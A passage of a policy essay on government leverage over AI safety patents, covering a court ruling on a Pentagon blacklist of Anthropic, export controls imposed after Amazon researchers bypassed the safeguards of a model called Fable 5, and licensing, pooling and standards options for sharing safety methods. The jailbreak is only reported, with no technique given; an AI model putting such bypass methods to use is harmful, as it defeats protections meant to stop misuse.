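In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work. But it said the department was free to choose its own AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also fighting a separate designation under another law. The Washington Examiner reports that on 3 September a Pentagon official said publicly that the company was still a supply-chain risk.

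A government could therefore probably require its own AI suppliers to license their safety patents, but it would have a weaker case for trying to ruin a company that refused. Such a requirement might be enough for most developers. Anthropic was defending principles it considered essential, but it had already agreed to share patents through SAIL.

The government's control over exports proved more powerful. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls.

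By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised to:

- give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards
- share the safeguards it builds in response to serious misuse, so that officials can test them
- provide staff and computing power for joint research

Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. None of this involved patents. The government obtained access to working safeguards and the people who build them, which a patent licence would not have provided. We can't credit the order with all of these commitments, because Anthropic says some reflect earlier work with the government. The company promised the safeguards to officials, not to its competitors.

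Other developers noticed, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now decides when companies may release their most powerful models, although Congress never explicitly gave it that authority and the president's June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Conner (2026) notes in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that the rules had still not been published in October.

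This gives the government leverage much like that of a patent owner engaged in hold-up. A developer waiting for approval has already spent heavily on training and loses sales every week. Officials could ask for its safety patents in return for a quick approval, and many developers would probably agree.

But the threat has weaknesses. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis for the June order "novel and uncertain". Export rules cover the release of technology, but a person who sends a question to Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. At least one company had sued over the order by 23 June. Controls are also hard to justify if other models can do the same things. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one from a Chinese developer, could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

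Even with a secure legal basis, the main problem would be that export controls and federal contracts give the government power over companies that sell AI, and those companies are not known to be blocking one another's safety work. A non-practising entity has no model whose export the government could restrict and no contract it could cancel. Universities are easier to influence because they depend on federal research money. For everyone else, the government would need the legal power to override the patent.

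### Using licences to require safety

Some proposals would use intellectual property to make developers behave safely, instead of removing it as an obstacle. Vendrov and Kozak's *A Viral License for AI Safety* borrows from the GPL, a free software licence. Anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code must release the whole program on the same terms, so the terms spread from one program to the next. The paper suggests attaching safety conditions to AI code and trained models in the same way. A developer that built on such code or models might have to accept an outside audit, test its own model for weaknesses before release, and pass the same conditions on to the next user.

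A commenter on the proposal objected that large companies avoid GPL code and write their own. Vendrov replied that most of the proposed safety conditions would add only a small cost, whereas the GPL prevents a company from keeping its software proprietary. A second commenter pointed out that developers could keep all their profits if they followed the safety rules. Both replies are fair, but the leading developers could still avoid the licence easily, because copyright protects the code and not the method, and these companies have the staff to rewrite almost anything. The licence would mainly bind small developers that rely on other people's models.

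Another commenter doubted that anyone could turn broad principles into terms clear enough for a lawyer to apply. Vendrov and Kozak suggest a committee of safety and policy experts, perhaps with an automated test, and lawsuits as a last resort. A requirement for an audit by a named organisation would be much easier to enforce than a promise to respect human rights.

Patents would close the loophole for rewritten code, because a patent covers the method however a company writes the program. Some legal scholars have proposed combining the two approaches through an organisation that would acquire AI patents, license them only to developers that accepted ethical conditions, and sue the others as a non-practising entity would.

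This plan would work only if the organisation owned patents that developers could not avoid, and nobody has shown which AI patents those are. If it found such patents, it would have to buy them from owners who knew what they were worth. American courts might also refuse to grant an injunction to an organisation with no product of its own. A rich developer could then ignore the safety conditions and pay damages, while a start-up that could not afford a lawsuit would have to comply.

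Kasap's pool has a more modest aim. It would offer small companies packages of patents that help them meet new AI rules, with discounts for those that license more. The US Justice Department cleared a similar programme in 2021, in which 15 universities offer patents on technologies including self-driving vehicles. Customers can license one patent, a group or the whole collection.

But a patent pool might not give small companies what they lack. Kasap cites an estimate that a company with up to 100 employees would spend between €264,000 and €401,450 to set up and maintain the quality-management system that European law requires for high-risk AI. A patent licence would do little to reduce that cost, because the company would still need staff, records and tests.

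### Cheaper ways to share

Publishing a method is the cheapest alternative to a compulsory pool, and it prevents anyone from patenting the same method later. Publication kept basic training on human feedback free without a government having to set a price or appoint a board. A government could encourage more publication by funding safety research on condition that the results are published. But publication can't remove existing patents, and it would be unwise to publish details that help people get around a filter.

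A pledge not to sue covers existing patents, but only those of the company that makes it. The government could improve on pledges like OpenAI's by drafting a standard version that has no broad exceptions and binds anyone who later buys the patents. It could then require its AI suppliers to sign. Developers that already use their patents only for defence would give up very little.

Companies can also share working tools. In September 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the Open Secure AI Alliance was joining it to build a "shared, open defense stack". A small developer can run open software directly, but with only a patent licence it would still have to write its own code.

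Licensing duties tied to a technical standard are more useful for methods that must work across companies. The European body that sets mobile phone standards, for example, requires an owner that declares a patent essential to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The owner accepts this in advance, usually because it wants its technology in the standard. These duties don't prevent arguments over price. Avanci raised its charge per 4G car from $15 to $20 as more patent owners joined, and Tesla has challenged its 5G rate in a British court.

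They also don't bind a patent owner that stayed out of the standard, as KeeeX did. A government can reduce this risk by searching for patents before it makes a standard compulsory. If an outsider owns one and won't offer workable terms, engineers can still choose a different format at little cost, but once thousands of products depend on the format, changing it may cost more than the patent is worth.

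Compulsion would still be useful if a patent turned up too late for that. But the government would then need a licence to only that patent, at a price a court could review, and could leave other patent owners alone. A short law modelled on the Clean Air Act could provide this without creating a pool.
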